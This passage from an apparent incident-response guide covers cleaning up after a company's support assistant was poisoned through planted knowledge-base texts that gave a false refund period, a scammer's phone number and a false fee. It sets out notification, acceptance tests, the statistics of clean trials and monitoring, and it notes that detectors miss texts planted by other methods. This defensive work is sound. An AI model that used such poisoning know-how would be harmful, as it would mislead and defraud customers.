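The team should notify customers in order of the harm they can still avoid. The 180 people who received the false support number may be about to give a criminal their password, so the team should warn them first. Two of the planted refund chunks also contain that number, so this group could be larger. The team should then warn customers who are planning a return, followed by those who paid or expected to pay the false delivery fee. If the company can't identify the users, it can put a notice in the assistant and on the relevant help pages.

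The company may have to honour some of the false answers. OWASP's guide describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The guide attributes that error to the model rather than to poisoning, but a customer who relied on a poisoned answer would be in much the same position. The refund team should ask the company's lawyers before telling 900 people that the 90-day promise was a mistake.

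The company may also need to notify regulators. A false refund period isn't a personal data breach, but the attacker may have read customer records through the stolen employee account. Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance lists other regimes for critical infrastructure, finance and health, and recommends legal advice because the rules differ so much.

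If the assistant can take actions as well as answer questions, the team has to trace those actions too. It might have approved late refunds, changed account details or opened support tickets. Rerunning those tasks with clean documents could issue the same refund twice. Wang and colleagues' program for repairing faulty agent memories reruns actions with outside effects only if the system can reset them, repeat them safely or compensate for them.

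Some actions are better not reversed. The company could remove bank details that the attacker had inserted, but it would be hard to justify taking back refunds from customers who had followed its own assistant's advice.

### The acceptance tests

After the rebuild, the team tests the new index with the answer cache switched off. Otherwise, hundreds of test questions could return one saved answer.

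| Test | What the team runs | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Reported question | The logged wording, 300 times | "14 days" every time |
| Paraphrases | 300 different refund questions, once each | Correct answers, with no planted chunk in the top 50 |
| Removed texts | 25 past questions for each of the twelve texts | Correct answers, with no planted chunk in the top 50 |
| Legitimate content | 500 questions with known answers, on the frozen copy and the new index | No answer gets worse |
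| Return | All the tests again after the next synchronisation | The same results |

Looking at the top 50 chunks can reveal a planted text just below the cutoff, such as the refund chunks originally at ranks 11 and 13. The team should also require the system to give the correct answer, not just stop giving the false one. In the RAGForensics experiments, deleting planted texts stopped most attacks but often failed to restore the correct answer.

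The paraphrases should cover the subject broadly. In tests by Xu and colleagues, texts planted for one group of questions also appeared in the top five results for 12% to 38% of other questions on the same subject, but for none of 40 questions on unrelated subjects. Rewording only the original complaint could therefore miss other affected refund questions, and testing random subjects would probably miss the attack.

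The set of legitimate questions shows what the cleanup damaged. If the removal damaged the answers to 1% of questions, a random set of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 500 would have a 99% chance. But if it damaged only one answer in 10,000, a random set of 500 would have a 95% chance of missing it. The team should therefore add questions about each genuine passage near a removed text, such as one on free returns for damaged parcels. If an answer seems to have got worse, the team should ask the question again on both indexes, because answers vary.

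If a planted document doesn't reappear after one nightly synchronisation, that is weak evidence that the cleanup worked. AWS's *Delete documents from a knowledge base directly* warns that a document left in the connected storage bucket may return at a later synchronisation. But AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base* says that an ordinary run skips documents without detected changes, so a copy still in the bucket may not return that night.

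The team should also run a full import into a test copy and try to upload a slightly edited planted file to see whether the new controls stop it. It can then restore an old backup there and check that the deletion list still applies.

### What 300 clean answers show

No finite number of tests can show that a bad answer will never occur, but it can limit how often one is likely to occur. Let p be the chance of a bad answer. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

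(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to the refund assistant, assuming that 100 customers a day ask about the refund period.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible bad answers a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26 |
| 30 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 3% | 3 |
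| 300 | 1% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

So ten clean replays would be consistent with a failure rate of one in four. If the rate were 1% or more, a run of 300 clean answers would happen at most about 5% of the time, but such a run doesn't establish that the rate is 1%.

One bad answer in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, but the team should find out which chunk caused that answer before doing any more statistics.

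The bound applies only to questions like those tested. Asking one question 300 times measures how much the model's answers to that question vary, not how the system handles different wordings. Asking 30 questions ten times each doesn't provide 300 independent questions, so a cautious team would treat this as 30 questions, which gives a bound of 10%.

Pooling results can also hide a weak test. Asking 25 questions about each of the twelve planted texts gives 300 in total, but the bound for any one text is still about 11%. The retrieval check helps because it can show directly that the removed chunk is missing.

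If the person or model checking the answers misses one bad answer in ten, the bound rises to 3/(0.9n), or 1.1% for 300 trials.

### When the reported question passes too early

Suppose the team had stopped after removing the seven refund chunks, then asked the reported question 300 times and gotten "14 days" every time. That result would support a failure rate below about 1% for that question, but customers would still be getting a false delivery fee, a scammer's phone number and other wrong information from five other planted chunks.

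A random sample of customer questions probably wouldn't reveal the problem. Those five chunks caused 730 false answers among 2.1 million, or about one in 2,900, so a sample of 300 questions would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Questions tied to each text are much more likely to reveal it, but the team can write them only for texts it has found. The acceptance tests therefore can't replace the earlier searches for related texts.

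### Watching for a return

When the tests pass, the team can replace the fixed refund text with normal answers, perhaps for a small share of customers at first. It should keep running a short set of test questions every day and after each large import. It should also set alerts for the planted hashes and the false support number in new documents and answers.

A detector calibrated on one attack method may miss texts planted by another. Xu and colleagues tested a detector that caught 125 of 128 planted texts made by the method used to calibrate it, but only 4 of 64 made by a different method. It also wrongly refused 65 of 320 legitimate items. For risky sources, the operator can keep new texts out of search until they pass a check. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this delayed legitimate content by 0.6 seconds normally and 6.3 seconds when checks were backed up, although a human review would take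 much longer.

The heightened monitoring should last at least until the company has destroyed or cleaned every backup made during the attack.

### The closing report

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. The closing report should let someone who wasn't involved check the team's conclusions. It should record:

- the reported question and answer, and a timeline from the first malicious import to the last test
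- the hash, source and fate of every planted text, and the evidence that connects it to the others
- the searches the team ran, the dates they covered and any gaps in the logs
- the legitimate content that the team removed, restored or lost
- the number of affected answers, who received a correction, and which actions the company reversed or left in place
- the test questions, number of trials, failures, and versions of the index and model
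- the cause that let the texts in, the person responsible for fixing it, and the date when monitoring ends

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* says such a check should produce a scoped verification report, not a guarantee that the system has forgotten everything. The refund company could write, "We asked the assistant 300 differently worded refund questions, once each, on 14 May, and it gave no false answers." The tests would not support the statement "We have removed the attack."

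The survey also recommends keeping enough records for people to challenge a decision. The employee whose account the attacker stole should be able to see which of their documents the team removed and ask for the genuine ones back.

The team should store the report outside the folders that feed the assistant. A report that quotes the false 90-day rule and the scammer's phone number would rank highly for questions about both, and the wiki connector could import it the same night.
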